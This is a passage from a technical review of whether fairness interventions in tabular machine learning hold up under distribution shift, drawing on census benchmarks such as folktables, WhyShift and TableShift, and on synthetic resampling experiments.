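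Most methods have settings to tune, and the data used for tuning can change a test's result. Gardner and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. Liu and colleagues compared four selection rules for models trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico. Three rules used only source data, selecting for the best average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups or the best accuracy for the worst subgroup, and all three led to similar accuracy in Puerto Rico. The fourth rule selected the model with the best accuracy on a sample from Puerto Rico. It substantially improved tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, and distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among populations close to the source. A method tuned on target data can therefore look robust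 because of the extra data. The strictness of a fairness constraint is also a setting, so a researcher who selects by accuracy alone will tend to pick a loose constraint and may then report that the intervention had little effect.

The untreated baseline on the target must use the same learning algorithm as the treated model. Ding and colleagues did this when they moved models between states, testing each model with and without adjusted thresholds.

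The gap on the source also has to be measured on people whose data was not used to fit the intervention. Thresholds chosen on a sample close the gap in that sample, including whatever part of it was due to chance, so the gap reopens a little on new people from the same population, even without any shift.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose a model detects 80% of the positives in both groups, on the source and on the target, so the true gap in true positive rates is zero everywhere. The target sample contains 5,000 positives from group 1 but only 50 from group 2. The standard error of a measured rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is

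√(0.8 × 0.2 / n),

where n is the number of positives. This is 0.057 for group 2 and 0.006 for group 1. The standard error of the difference is √(0.057² + 0.006²), which is still 0.057, because nearly all the noise comes from the small group. About 95% of samples will give a difference within 1.96 × 0.057 = 0.11 of zero. One test in twenty will therefore show a gap of more than 11 percentage points between groups that the model treats equally.

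The average absolute gap is 0.057 × √(2/π) = 0.045, or 4.5 points. Averaging absolute gaps over many targets does not remove this error. Fifty states with 50 positives each would show an average of about 4.5 points even if the true gap were zero in every state. The equalized odds gap is usually the larger of two differences, which raises the figure further.

Comparing the source with the target adds more noise. If both samples have only 50 positives from group 2, the change in the gap has a standard error of 8 points, so 95% of the time chance alone can move the gap by up to 16 points in either direction. Measuring a single gap to within 2 points would take about 1,500 positives from the smaller group.

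Groups this small are common even in large surveys. In the 2018 census data that Liu and colleagues use to predict income, South Dakota has 4,899 people, of whom 5.2%, or about 255, are non-white women. If these women earned more than $50,000 at the statewide rate of 27%, only 69 of them would be positives. The real number is probably lower because women are less likely to earn that much.

Confidence intervals reveal the problem. Ding and colleagues give 95% Newcombe intervals, which are designed for the difference between two proportions. When they raised the income cutoff in one experiment, so few people remained above it that the intervals for equal opportunity became too wide to compare methods meaningfully. A researcher can also draw many samples from the source, each with as many people from each group as the target sample, and record the gap in each. If the target's gap falls within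 their range, chance alone could explain it. The effect of an intervention is often easier to measure than the gap itself, because the treated and untreated models make decisions about the same people. An unusual sample affects both models, so much of its influence cancels out when they are compared.

### Census data and the kind of shift they contain

Ding and colleagues released their data as folktables, a software package that draws on the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. It offers five prediction tasks:

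- whether a person earns more than $50,000
- whether a person on a low income has public health insurance
- whether a young adult lives at the same address as a year earlier
- whether a person has a job
- whether a commute takes more than 20 minutes.

Each task is available for the fifty states and Puerto Rico and for every year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. Every dataset records age, race and sex. For 2018 alone, each task has between 620,937 and 3,236,107 records. The shifts occur naturally between places and years.

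The package was meant to replace UCI Adult, a set of 48,842 records from a 1994 census survey that more than 300 fairness papers had used. Adult comes from a single year and has no ready-made target population. Its income cutoff of $50,000 was high for the time, at the 88th percentile of income for Black people and the 89th for women, so few people in these disadvantaged groups are positives. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with other cutoffs and found that the same interventions reduced accuracy much more when the cutoff was near $25,000. A result on Adult may therefore depend on the arbitrary income cutoff as well as on the method.

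They tested three interventions on folktables: the feature-rewriting method, the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues, and the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. They did not test reweighing.

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift to find out what kinds of shift such data contain. Its five datasets cover three of the folktables tasks, American traffic accidents, and taxi rides in New York City and three Latin American cities. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations using 22 methods. For each pair of source and target, they divided the loss of accuracy into two parts. They compared the model's error rates in the two places on people whose features are common in both. Because these people have matching features, any difference in error comes from conditional shift. The rest of the loss comes from the change in the features.

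The main analysis covered 169 pairs. In 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift explained over half of the loss (the paper's introduction gives 80%). Moving models from California to Puerto Rico reduced accuracy by 10.3 points, and conditional shift accounted for 89% of that loss. The likely reason is a missing feature, because the loss shrank to 2.1 points when the researchers added each person's ability to speak English. Adding the same feature made no significant difference for models moved from California to South Dakota.

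In some cases, though, changes in the features were the main cause of the performance loss. This was true for a public health insurance model trained on New York data from 2010 and tested on data from 2017, and for most of the larger losses in accident models trained on data from Florida or Minnesota.

WhyShift tested 22 methods, including five fairness interventions: constrained training with three different constraints and two versions of post-processing. The groups were men and women in the census data and hours of the day in the traffic data, which have no sensitive attribute. WhyShift measured average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), but no fairness gap, so its experiments don't show how the interventions affect the gap under shift. On the target data, the interventions were mostly about as accurate as the untreated model. One exception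 was a threshold method for taxi rides, whose accuracy fell from 84.1% in New York to 54.3% in Bogotá, while the untreated model's fell from 86.5% to 73.0%.

### What this means for methods that assume covariate shift

Some methods for fairness under shift assume that only the distribution of features changes. They weight the source examples to match the target's feature distribution, then fit the intervention using the source outcomes. If the relationship between features and outcome has changed, those outcomes are misleading.

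Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a strong file and nobody with a weak one. On the target, half of each group has a strong file. On the source, 80% of people with strong files repay, and 40% of those with weak files. The weighted source data then give both groups a true positive rate of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%,

and the equal opportunity gap appears to be zero. But suppose that on the target, people in group 2 with weak files repay 80% of the time, perhaps because they have income that the files omit. Group 2's true positive rate is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 50%, and the real gap is 17 points. Collecting more target records without outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

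The demographic parity gap does not have this problem because it does not depend on who repays. If WhyShift's finding also holds for the user's populations, a method that assumes covariate shift is more trustworthy for demographic parity than for equal opportunity or equalized odds.

The finding is a limited guide to fairness because it concerns lost accuracy, and a gap between groups can change for other reasons. It also describes only the pairs with large losses. With California as the source, accuracy in the income task fell by more than 5 points for only 14 of the 50 targets. This helps explain how Chen and colleagues, who tested which distributions had changed, could find that features shifted more than income between states, since a large change in the features may reduce a model's accuracy only slightly.

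In Gardner and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the loss of accuracy was correlated with the change in how common the outcome was (a correlation of about 0.7) and had no clear relation to conditional shift. The disagreement may partly be one of terminology, because Gardner and colleagues count any change in the frequency of the outcome as label shift. In WhyShift's data, 41% of Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of Puerto Ricans. This is a large label shift by that definition, although Liu and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to conditional shift.

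### Benchmarks with other domains and other shifts

TableShift, a collection by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 tasks. Four use the same census survey as folktables, seven concern health, and the others cover voting, home-equity loans, college completion and answers in an online tutoring system. Some tasks hold out a region or a group of schools for testing, while others hold out a category of people. For example, the public health insurance task trains a model on people without disabilities and tests it on people with disabilities.

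Holding out a demographic group limits what a researcher can learn about fairness. The diabetes task uses white non-Hispanic people as the source and everyone else as the target, so an intervention meant to equalise outcomes between white and non-white patients would have only one of those groups to train on. A researcher could still study sex, which the diabetes data also record. The loan and college tasks are less useful for studying fairness, because the loan data contain no explicit information about race and each college record describes an institution, not a person.

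The choice of tasks is another limitation. Gardner and colleagues kept only shifts that significantly changed the accuracy of well-tuned models. For sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, moving between two hospitals did not reduce accuracy, so they divided patients by length of stay instead. But a demographic parity gap can grow while accuracy stays the same, as in an earlier example, and a benchmark that selects shifts by lost accuracy would exclude such cases. None of the 19 methods they tested was a fairness intervention. They included the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, but defined its groups by attributes such as place or outcome rather than by a sensitive attribute to be protected.

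The Bank Account Fraud suite gives researchers more control over the shift. Jesus and colleagues added noise to real bank account applications to protect applicants' privacy, trained a generative model on them, and used it to produce six artificial datasets of one million applications each. The data cover eight months and record age, income and employment status. Researchers usually train on the first six months and test on the last two. Lenders never learn what refused applicants would have done, but the bank had screened out few applicants beforehand, so the data mostly avoid this problem.

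In two of the six datasets, the relation between age and fraud changes over time. In Variant IV, the fraud rates in the two age groups are 0.3% and 1.7% during the training months, and 1.5% in both during the test months. This is close to a label shift within groups, and it is a severe test for reweighing. Because the groups are of equal size, reweighing on the training data would give fraud cases a weight of 3.3 in the first group and 0.59 in the second, but in the test months every weight should be 1. Variant V has a conditional shift in one group, where two additional features make fraud easier to detect only during the training months, as if fraudsters had learned to avoid detection.

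Jesus and colleagues tested 100 models on each dataset, all without a fairness intervention, and encouraged others to try interventions. They compared false positive rates because a positive prediction here means a refused account. On the basic dataset, the best models flagged honest applicants over the age of 50 more than three times as often as honest younger applicants, so an intervention has a large gap to reduce. The data are still artificial, though, and an intervention that fails on Variant IV fails under a change that the researchers designed.

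In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) present FairGround, the broadest collection of datasets, but it has no shifts. They combined its 44 tabular datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios. They then ran seven interventions and an untreated baseline on every scenario with five random splits, which made 5,440 models in total. No intervention was consistently the best, and many changed a model's scores by no more than 0.01. The most consistent predictor of an intervention's effect on the equalized odds gap was how easily a person's group could be guessed from the other features.

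This is a large-scale refitting test. It shows that a method's success on one dataset is weak evidence about its success on another, but it doesn't show what happens when a model fitted on one dataset is applied to another. The 44 datasets are also less varied than their number implies. Ten are versions of the folktables tasks, four are versions of one bank-marketing dataset and three are versions of COMPAS. Almost 60% of the datasets come from the United States. Some of the related datasets could still be used for a transfer test. For example, FairGround includes three panels of the same survey of medical spending, two from 2015 and one from 2016, so a researcher could fit an intervention on one panel and test it on another.

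The table compares these collections of tabular data. Researchers use separate datasets for medical images and photographs of faces.

| Collection and domain | Shifts | Sensitive attributes | Did its creators test fairness interventions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| folktables: income, insurance, housing, jobs, commuting | Natural, between states and years | Age, race, sex | Yes, by refitting and from source to target |
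| WhyShift: income, insurance, housing | Natural, mostly conditional between states; one resampled covariate shift | Age, race, sex | Yes, but they measured accuracy, not gaps |
| WhyShift: accidents, taxi rides | Natural, between states or cities | None | Yes, with the hour of the day as the group, and for accuracy only |
| TableShift: census and voting | Natural, by region, education or disability | Age, race and sex in the census survey | No |
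| TableShift: health | Natural, by race, body weight, poverty, insurance, admission source or length of stay | Race and sex in several tasks | No |
| TableShift: loans, colleges, tutoring | Natural, by credit risk, type of college or school | No race in the loan data; college records describe institutions | No |
| Bank Account Fraud: account applications | Synthetic, over eight months; label shift within groups in Variant IV, conditional shift in Variant V | Age, income, employment status | No |
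| FairGround: law, economics, finance, education and others | No source and target pairs | Varies; often sex, race or age | Yes, by refitting only |

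## Do interventions hold when a model moves to another state or a later year?

In American census data, fairness interventions have held up better across years than across states. An intervention that closes a gap between groups in one state often leaves a gap in another, although in the few studies that report figures, that gap is usually smaller than it would be without the intervention. Between 2014 and 2018, gaps barely changed, with or without an intervention. But the American economy was stable in those years, and the tests across years differed from the tests across states.

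### Differences between states before any transfer

Most of this work builds on experiments by Ding and colleagues. Their main task was predicting income, with race as the sensitive attribute and demographic parity as the aim. Their untreated model was a gradient-boosted ensemble of five decision trees, each at most five levels deep. Each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their predictions. They compared this model with the same kind of model after applying learned fair representations (the feature-rewriting method described earlier), the reductions method or group thresholds.

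The researchers first tested refitting in each of the fifty states, training on 80% of a state's 2018 records and testing on the other 20%. Group thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. The effect of fair representations ranged from about 10 points to almost nothing, with no visible change in Hawaii. These weak results may be partly due to tuning, because the researchers tuned the tree ensemble on the income task but took the settings for fair representations from a software tutorial on the older UCI Adult data.

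Some of the spread is probably noise. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) reports only 20 Black people in Montana in the 2019 data, and its percentages imply about 74 in Maine. If the 2018 counts were similar, a test set with a fifth of the records would contain about 4 Black people in Montana and 15 in Maine. With 4 people, a selection rate of 30% has a standard error of 23 percentage points. In Maine, none of the three methods visibly changed the equal opportunity result, but perhaps only five Black people in the test set earned more than $50,000.

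### From one state to another

Ding and colleagues ran the source-to-target test only on the untreated model and the model with group thresholds, so their results don't show how fair representations or the reductions method transfer between states. Both models' accuracy and demographic parity gaps varied widely across the other 49 states, and could rise or fall. Thresholds that equalised selection rates in the source state often failed to do so in other states. Results were also unpredictable when the researchers repeated the test with equal opportunity as the aim, and with demographic parity on the other four folktables tasks. They plotted each state separately and gave no average effect, so it is hard to tell how often the source state's thresholds were still better than none.

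Two later studies report results for models with and without a fairness intervention. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* trained logistic regression models on data from 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were White. It applied the reductions method and a post-processing method that does not need a person's race when making a decision, each with a tolerance of about 1 percentage point.

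*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested small neural networks trained on Michigan data on data from California, and ones trained on 2016 data on data from 2018, with sex as the sensitive attribute. One intervention was a fairness penalty, which adds the difference between the average predictions for men and women to the training loss. The other was adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict a person's sex from the first network's output, and trains the first to make that prediction harder.

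The table gives the demographic parity gaps on the target for the income task, in percentage points.

| Move | Sensitive attribute | Intervention | Untreated gap | Treated gap | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to 11 states | Race | Reductions method | 12.2 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| California to 11 states | Race | Post-processing | 12.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Michigan to California | Sex | Fairness penalty | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
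| Michigan to California | Sex | Adversarial training | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 2016 to 2018 | Sex | Fairness penalty | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2016 to 2018 | Sex | Adversarial training | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Every intervention here left a smaller gap than the untreated model had. In the California test, though, the models no longer met the 1-point tolerance set in their home state. Their gaps in the new states averaged 7.9 and 4.0 points.

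The ranking of the two methods is not reliable. When equal opportunity was the fairness criterion for the California models instead, the reductions method left a smaller gap (3.6 points) than post-processing (5.7 points), compared with 8.1 points without an intervention. The post-processing gaps also varied by about 2 points between runs. Neither method lowered average accuracy in the new states, which was 75.1% without an intervention and between 75.3% and 76.3% with one.

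The interventions helped the neural networks much less when the task was to predict employment, because the untreated gaps were only about 1 point. Neither the fairness penalty nor adversarial training reduced them by more than about 0.3 points. In the move from 2016 to 2018, the gap was slightly larger with adversarial training than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. After the move to California, the fairness penalty reduced the gap from 0.7 to 0.4 points but lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 75.3%.

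In the California test, the interventions made the groups' selection rates more equal but the overall selection rate less steady. The gap between groups does not capture this second effect. The researchers measured it by comparing the share of all people a model selected with the untreated model's average prediction in California. In the worst of the 11 states, the difference was 3.2 points for the untreated model, 5.5 for the reductions method and 6.9 for post-processing. A lender using these interventions could approve noticeably fewer or more people than planned.

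A change in group proportions alone cannot explain this drift. If White people make up a share π of a state, the overall selection rate is

overall rate = (1−π) × r₀ + π × r₁,

where r₁ is the selection rate for White people and r₀ the rate for everyone else. If r₀ and r₁ were the same in every state, the overall rate would change with π at a speed equal to the gap, r₁ − r₀. For the post-processed model, the average gap was 4 points. But the overall rate fell about five times as fast as that, by roughly 22 points for each increase of 1 in π (that is, from no White residents to only White residents). People in the same group must therefore have had different features in different states, which is the kind of shift that can reopen a demographic parity gap.

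### One national model or many local ones

An organisation that works in every state can avoid some of these transfers by fitting a separate model for each state. Ding and colleagues compared this approach with a single national model, measuring the gap between White and Black people across the whole country in both cases.

| | National accuracy | National gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state gap |
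|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Local models with group thresholds were a point more accurate than the national model with thresholds, and both were close to parity. Most of that advantage is probably unrelated to fairness, since local models without an intervention were also about a point more accurate. The thresholds reduced accuracy by about 2.5 points in both the local and national models. Fitting locally mattered more for fair representations, which narrowed the gap between groups by 2.9 points when fitted locally and 1.1 points when fitted nationally.

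A model can select two groups at equal rates nationally but at different rates within each state. Suppose two states have the same number of White residents as each other and the same number of Black residents as each other. A model selects 60% of White people and 50% of Black people in one state, and 30% and 40% in the other. It selects 45% of each group overall, even though each state has a gap of 10 percentage points. An organisation that answers to state regulators would need to check each state separately.

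Local fitting also requires outcome data from every state. Ghodsi and colleagues trained a linear classifier (apparently logistic regression) in each of 51 places, the fifty states and Puerto Rico, and tested each model in the other 50. They also trained a national model. The sensitive attribute was race, coded as White, Black or Other. They then repeated the tests with two interventions applied together, reweighing and a "prejudice remover", which adds a penalty to the training objective for predictions that depend on group membership.

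In the new places, the treated models, both local and national, had smaller gaps in false positive and false negative rates than the untreated ones. But the treated local models had larger gaps between White people and the Other group than between White and Black people, and this imbalance was greater than without the interventions. Averaging over all minority groups or comparing only White and Black people would have hidden the imbalance.

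The national model had smaller gaps than the typical local model, with and without the interventions. Its training data were both more varied and much larger, covering about 1.67 million people compared with 3,154 in Wyoming, so the comparison does not separate the benefits of size and variety. The researchers excluded the test records from training, but the paper does not make clear whether the training data still included other people from the test state. If it did, the national model had an advantage that a model moved to a new state would lack.

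After the intervention, the national model still had unusually large gaps between White and Black people in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. Chance could easily explain the gap in Montana, where the data included 20 Black residents, and perhaps the one in South Dakota, with about 50. Chance is less likely to explain the gaps in Arkansas and Missouri, where the data included roughly 1,500 and 2,200 Black residents.

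The study cannot show which intervention helped models transfer, because every model received both. The researchers also summarised each local model by its median gap over the 50 destinations, so a model could do badly in 20 of them without changing the median much. A small gap also did not always mean that a model worked well. The model from Puerto Rico, where only 12% of people earned more than $50,000, seemed fair in other places because it missed nearly all the high earners in every group.

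### Predicting failure from the distance between states

A lender would like to know before it enters a state whether its model will be fair there. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed measuring how different the new state is, using maximum mean discrepancy. This converts each population's features into an average position in a mathematical space and takes the distance between the two averages. In the simple linear version that they used, it is just the squared distance between the average features:

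MMD² = ‖ average features in state 1 − average features in state 2 ‖²

It is appealing because it can be computed without outcomes from the new state. They plotted each state's distance from the national data and its ratio of low to high earners, and argued that the national model was fairer in states closer to the national data on both measures. Virginia, for example, was closer than Indiana and had smaller gaps.

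The evidence for this is weak. It consists mainly of selected pairs of states, with no correlation between distance and unfairness. The three states for which the paper lists both distance and unfairness do not follow the pattern. North Carolina had the smallest total distance from the other states (1.81), Idaho the median (3.00) and Massachusetts the largest (17.72). Their equalized odds scores, which here add the gaps in the two error rates, were 0.35, 0.17 and 0.30, so the closest state had the worst score.

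The measure is also likely to miss important shifts. A state where half the workers are 30 and half are 50 has the same average age as one where every worker is 40, so the linear version would find no difference in age. The measure also compares whole states, but whether fairness transfers depends on the people within each group. And because it leaves out outcomes, it cannot detect a conditional shift, the main cause of the large accuracy losses between states in the WhyShift experiments. Leaving out outcomes matters more for equalized odds, the metric the researchers applied the measure to, than for demographic parity.

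### From 2014 to 2018

Ding and colleagues trained national models on 2014 data and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy on the income task fell slightly. The demographic parity gap stayed almost constant with and without each of the three interventions, so each intervention's effect barely changed, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still did in 2018. The researchers found the same stability when the interventions aimed for equal opportunity instead, and for demographic parity on the other four tasks.

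This is the most encouraging result in the census literature, and unlike the test between states, it covers all three interventions. It is less meaningful for fair representations, which reduced the gap only from 17.7 to 16.6 points on the national data for 2018. If the method worked as poorly on the 2014 data, the gap was stable but still large.

The temporal and geographic tests are also not directly comparable. In the temporal test, models were trained and tested on national data, where opposite changes in two states can cancel out. Chance also has little effect on the gap there, because a fifth of the national income data for 2018 is about 333,000 people. In the geographic test, models were trained on one state and tested on much smaller samples. A fairer comparison would train a model on a single state and test it both in that state four years later and in other states.

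*Explanation Shift* (2023) comes close to this design but doesn't measure fairness. It trained an income model on 2014 data from California, then trained a detector to recognise new populations by how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions. Of the states tested with 2018 data, California was the hardest to distinguish from the original population, so a change of year alone made less difference for that model than a change of both year and state. Kansas was the easiest to distinguish, mainly because of place of birth, race and working hours.

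### Why was time gentler than place?

Ding and colleagues left this question open. The tests by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that moving to another state mostly changed the makeup of the population, while moving to data from four years later mostly changed what people earned.

In the income task, this second kind of change would barely harm demographic parity. The cutoff stays at $50,000 while wages rise, so a nurse with the same education and hours is more likely to pass it in 2018 than in 2014. The model's features include occupation, education and hours but no amounts of money, so if each group's features stay the same, the demographic parity gap does too, as in the earlier example of rising interest rates. Accuracy still falls, because the model underestimates more people's pay.

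This would explain the pattern in the income data, but nobody has tested it directly. It does not explain why equal opportunity stayed stable, since that measure depends on who actually earns more than $50,000. For that gap to stay constant, the groups' true positive rates must have changed very little or changed by similar amounts. Rising wages also do not explain the results for the employment, insurance, housing or commuting tasks.

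If the explanation is right, the stability comes from the kind of change in those years and would not extend to a period when groups' jobs or hours changed at different rates. The United States had no recession from 2014 to 2018, and unemployment fell throughout. Stable gaps in that period are good evidence about slow change in a growing economy, but little evidence about a sudden shock. *ShapShift* (2026), which explains why a model's average prediction changes, still samples the pairs of populations in its experiments from the same 51 places and five years.

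### Across the pandemic

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, tracked models built on census data through the pandemic, but without a fairness intervention. They trained logistic regression models on 2013 data to predict employment, then tested them on data for 2014 to 2019 and 2021 to 2024. They left out 2020 because the Census Bureau did not release its standard estimates that year and published individual records with experimental weights instead. In 29 states, they compared a model that was never updated after 2013 with one retrained at fixed intervals. Each state had at least 100 White and 100 Black people in the data every year, which avoids the very small groups in Montana and Maine.

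Whether retraining made the model fairer depended on how survey records were counted. When every record counted equally, the gap in false positive rates between White and Black people was on average 0.7 points smaller with retraining than without it. When the same predictions were scored using the survey's weights, which adjust for some kinds of people being less likely to appear in the sample, the gap was 0.5 points larger. Retraining raised the false positive rate for Black people under both methods, by 0.6 or 1.1 points depending on the method.

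The averages cover all ten years, so they do not show what happened when the pandemic began. None of the census studies described here, including this one, fitted an intervention on data from before 2020 and tested it on later data. The result is still a reason for caution about small changes in census gaps. According to the folktables documentation, the records need weights to represent the American population. Applying them could reverse a difference of a point or less between two years, or between a treated and an untreated model.

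## What happens under shifts that researchers build themselves?

The census studies could show that a fairness gap reopened, but not which change in the data reopened it. With resampled or synthetic shifts, researchers can isolate the effect of a single change and choose how large to make it. If they simulate the data, they also know the correct answer for every person, which real records may not include.

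Shifts that researchers build are less realistic than natural ones, and the choice of shift can favour the method being tested. *FairSelect* (2026) uses simulated clinical datasets, each with the kind of bias that a particular intervention should correct. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) tests a new method on the kind of shift that the method targets. Success in such a test is weak evidence that a method will work under other shifts.

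### Resizing the four cells

*Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for generating many datasets from one. The method divides the records into four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome, and then changes the size of each cell. The user chooses only the totals, such as how many people belong to each group and how many have the positive outcome, and iterative proportional fitting calculates the four cell sizes.

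In the earlier reweighting example of 1,000 people, 300 of the 500 people in group 1 are positive, as are 100 of the 500 in group 2. Suppose the new scenario has 500 positives instead of 400, with the groups still equal in size.

1. Multiply both positive cells by 500/400 and both negative cells by 500/600. There are now 500 positives, but group 1 has grown to 542 people.
2. Multiply group 1's cells by 500/542 and group 2's by 500/458. The groups are now the right size, but there are only 483 positives.
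3. Repeat both steps until all the totals are right.

| | Source | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, positive | 300 | 375 | 346 | 355 |
| Group 1, negative | 200 | 167 | 154 | 145 |
| Group 2, positive | 100 | 125 | 136 | 145 |
| Group 2, negative | 400 | 333 | 364 | 355 |

The researchers then draw records at random from each original cell, with replacement, until the cell reaches its new size. People in the same group with the same outcome therefore have the same mix of features in every scenario. The resulting shift combines demographic shift and label shift.

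Each step multiplies the counts for a whole group or a whole outcome by the same number, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged. In the source data, the odds of a positive outcome are 300 to 200 in group 1 and 100 to 400 in group 2, which gives an odds ratio of six, and the ratio is still six in the final column. By this measure, the procedure never strengthens or weakens the association between group and outcome, which is what reweighing tries to remove. The difference between the groups' base rates does change, from 42 percentage points in this scenario to about 14 if 90% of people were positive.

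### Reweighing in 81 scenarios

Bhanot and colleagues varied the share of one group and the share of one outcome, each from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 81 scenarios. In each scenario, they trained random forests with and without reweighing and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted a model as fair if its equalized odds gap was at most 10 percentage points.

The first dataset came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The models predicted whether a patient would die within 30 days of admission. The groups were White and Black patients, and each scenario had 40,000 records. Reweighing met the limit in most scenarios but failed when 30% of patients died and most patients were White. In a population that was 80% White, reweighing generally left a smaller gap than no intervention, but the gap could still exceed the limit when 30% or 50%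 of patients died.

Some of the successes are weak evidence that reweighing makes models fairer. When 10% or 90% of patients died, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) was close to 50% with or without reweighing. A model can get that score by giving nearly everyone the same prediction, which also leaves almost no gap between groups.

On the second dataset, UCI Adult, with men and women as the groups, reweighing failed to bring the gap within the limit in almost every scenario. With equal numbers of men and women, it reduced the gap when 10% to 70% of people earned $50,000 or less, but increased it when 80% or 90% did. It also lowered balanced accuracy in all nine of those scenarios. Reweighing may have missed the limit partly because the metric was equalized odds, while removing the association between group and outcome is closer to demographic parity.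 But the ratio of the groups' selection rates, which measures demographic parity, was also outside the fair range in most of the Adult scenarios.

These were refitting tests, because the researchers calculated new weights for each scenario and took the training and test data from that same scenario. The results do not show what happens when a model trained with one scenario's weights is used in another. The researchers also copied records before splitting the data, so copies of one patient's record could end up in both the training and the test set, which may have made the models look better than they were.

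Bhanot (2023) reports a similar overall pattern in the thesis *Synthetic data generation and evaluation for fairness*, which includes this line of work. Fairness scores varied between datasets, and bias increased under certain shifts.

The earlier result about label shift implies that, in a source-to-target test on these 81 scenarios, a fixed model's equalized odds gap would be the same in all of them, apart from chance variation, but its demographic parity gap could change.

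In *Adversarial Auditing of Machine Learning Models under Compound Shift*, Bhanot, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a model once and tested it on many mixes, but without a fairness intervention. They replaced the grid with search algorithms that use earlier results to choose the next mix, looking for extreme combinations of balanced accuracy and equalized odds. For an intensive-care model, two of the three algorithms found worse scenarios in 81 attempts than any in the grid. In one of these, balanced accuracy was 54% and the equalized odds gap was 39 points.

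But the researchers drew every mix from the same test records, so the gap should hardly depend on the mix. Either the model already had a large gap on the original test data, or the sample was unlucky. A search that keeps the most extreme of 81 results will tend to select unlucky samples, so a developer should resample a scenario several times before trusting its score.

### When base rates change after training

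Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, ran a source-to-target test of this kind with interventions. The interventions act on a model's representation, the set of numbers it computes from each record before making a prediction. Some give the representations the same distribution in both groups. The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups too, which implies demographic parity. Others match the groups' distributions separately among positives and among negatives, which implies equalized odds.

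As with the metrics themselves, label shift should preserve alignment within outcomes but can break the alignment of whole groups.

The main experiments used five tabular datasets: Adult, a Dutch census, American crime figures by community, Taiwanese credit records and COMPAS. The alignment method was fair normalizing flows, which transforms the records so that the groups' distributions match. The researchers tried it at seven strengths, with two network sizes and two sets of features. They trained each version with three random seeds under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs including untreated baselines. One condition kept the groups' natural base rates, another made them equal, and the other two removed half or three-quarters of the positives from the group with the lower base rate.

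For the transfer test, the researchers trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, at the smallest and largest base-rate differences tested.

| What the intervention aligned | Metric | Equal base rates | Three-quarters of one group's positives removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups | Demographic parity gap | 2 | 19 |
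| Groups within each outcome | Equalized odds gap | 5 | 3 |
| Groups within each outcome | Demographic parity gap | 1 | 32 |

This is close to what theory predicts. The equalized odds gap should not change, and the 2-point change is small enough to be chance. If both groups have the same error rates, the demographic parity gap should grow to the difference in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Parikh and colleagues describe the loss of parity as exactly the difference in base rates, but that would require a perfect model. Their results fit the formula better. When they trained and tested models on the most skewed data, aligning groups within outcomes left a demographic parity gap of 18 points on Adult, where base rates differed by 27 points. On COMPAS, where the model was less accurate, the gap was 11 points and base rates differed by 35.

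The rise to 19 points, compared with 32, doesn't necessarily mean that aligning whole groups is more robust. Aligning whole groups often makes a model less accurate, and by the same formula, a less accurate model's selection rates follow the base rates less closely.

The loss of accuracy is partly unavoidable. If a model selects the same share s of both groups, a group with base rate p must have an error rate of at least |s − p|, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The researchers measured the loss on data with half of one group's positives removed. They used AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive higher than a random negative. Aligning whole groups lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets, while aligning within outcomes lowered it by at most 0.03.

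In the same refitting test, aligning whole groups increased the equalized odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets. On the Dutch census, the gap rose from 5 points without an intervention to 31. Aligning within outcomes reduced the gap on four of the five, and on Adult it fell from 28 points to 8. The exception was the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 records for an outcome. In 60 more runs on two chest X-ray tasks, both kinds of alignment reduced the gap, but aligning within outcomes reduced it more.

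The transfer result shows that alignment can be imperfect and still behave as the theory predicts, because separate classifiers could still predict a person's group from the representation slightly better than chance after whole-group alignment. But the researchers created the shift by removing positives, so it met the theory's main assumption by design. They also tested only shifts from equal to unequal base rates. Starting from a skewed source may be harder. When they trained and tested on Adult data with three-quarters of one group's positives removed, aligning within outcomes left an equalized odds gap of 20 points even without a shift.

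### Rare groups and misleading clues

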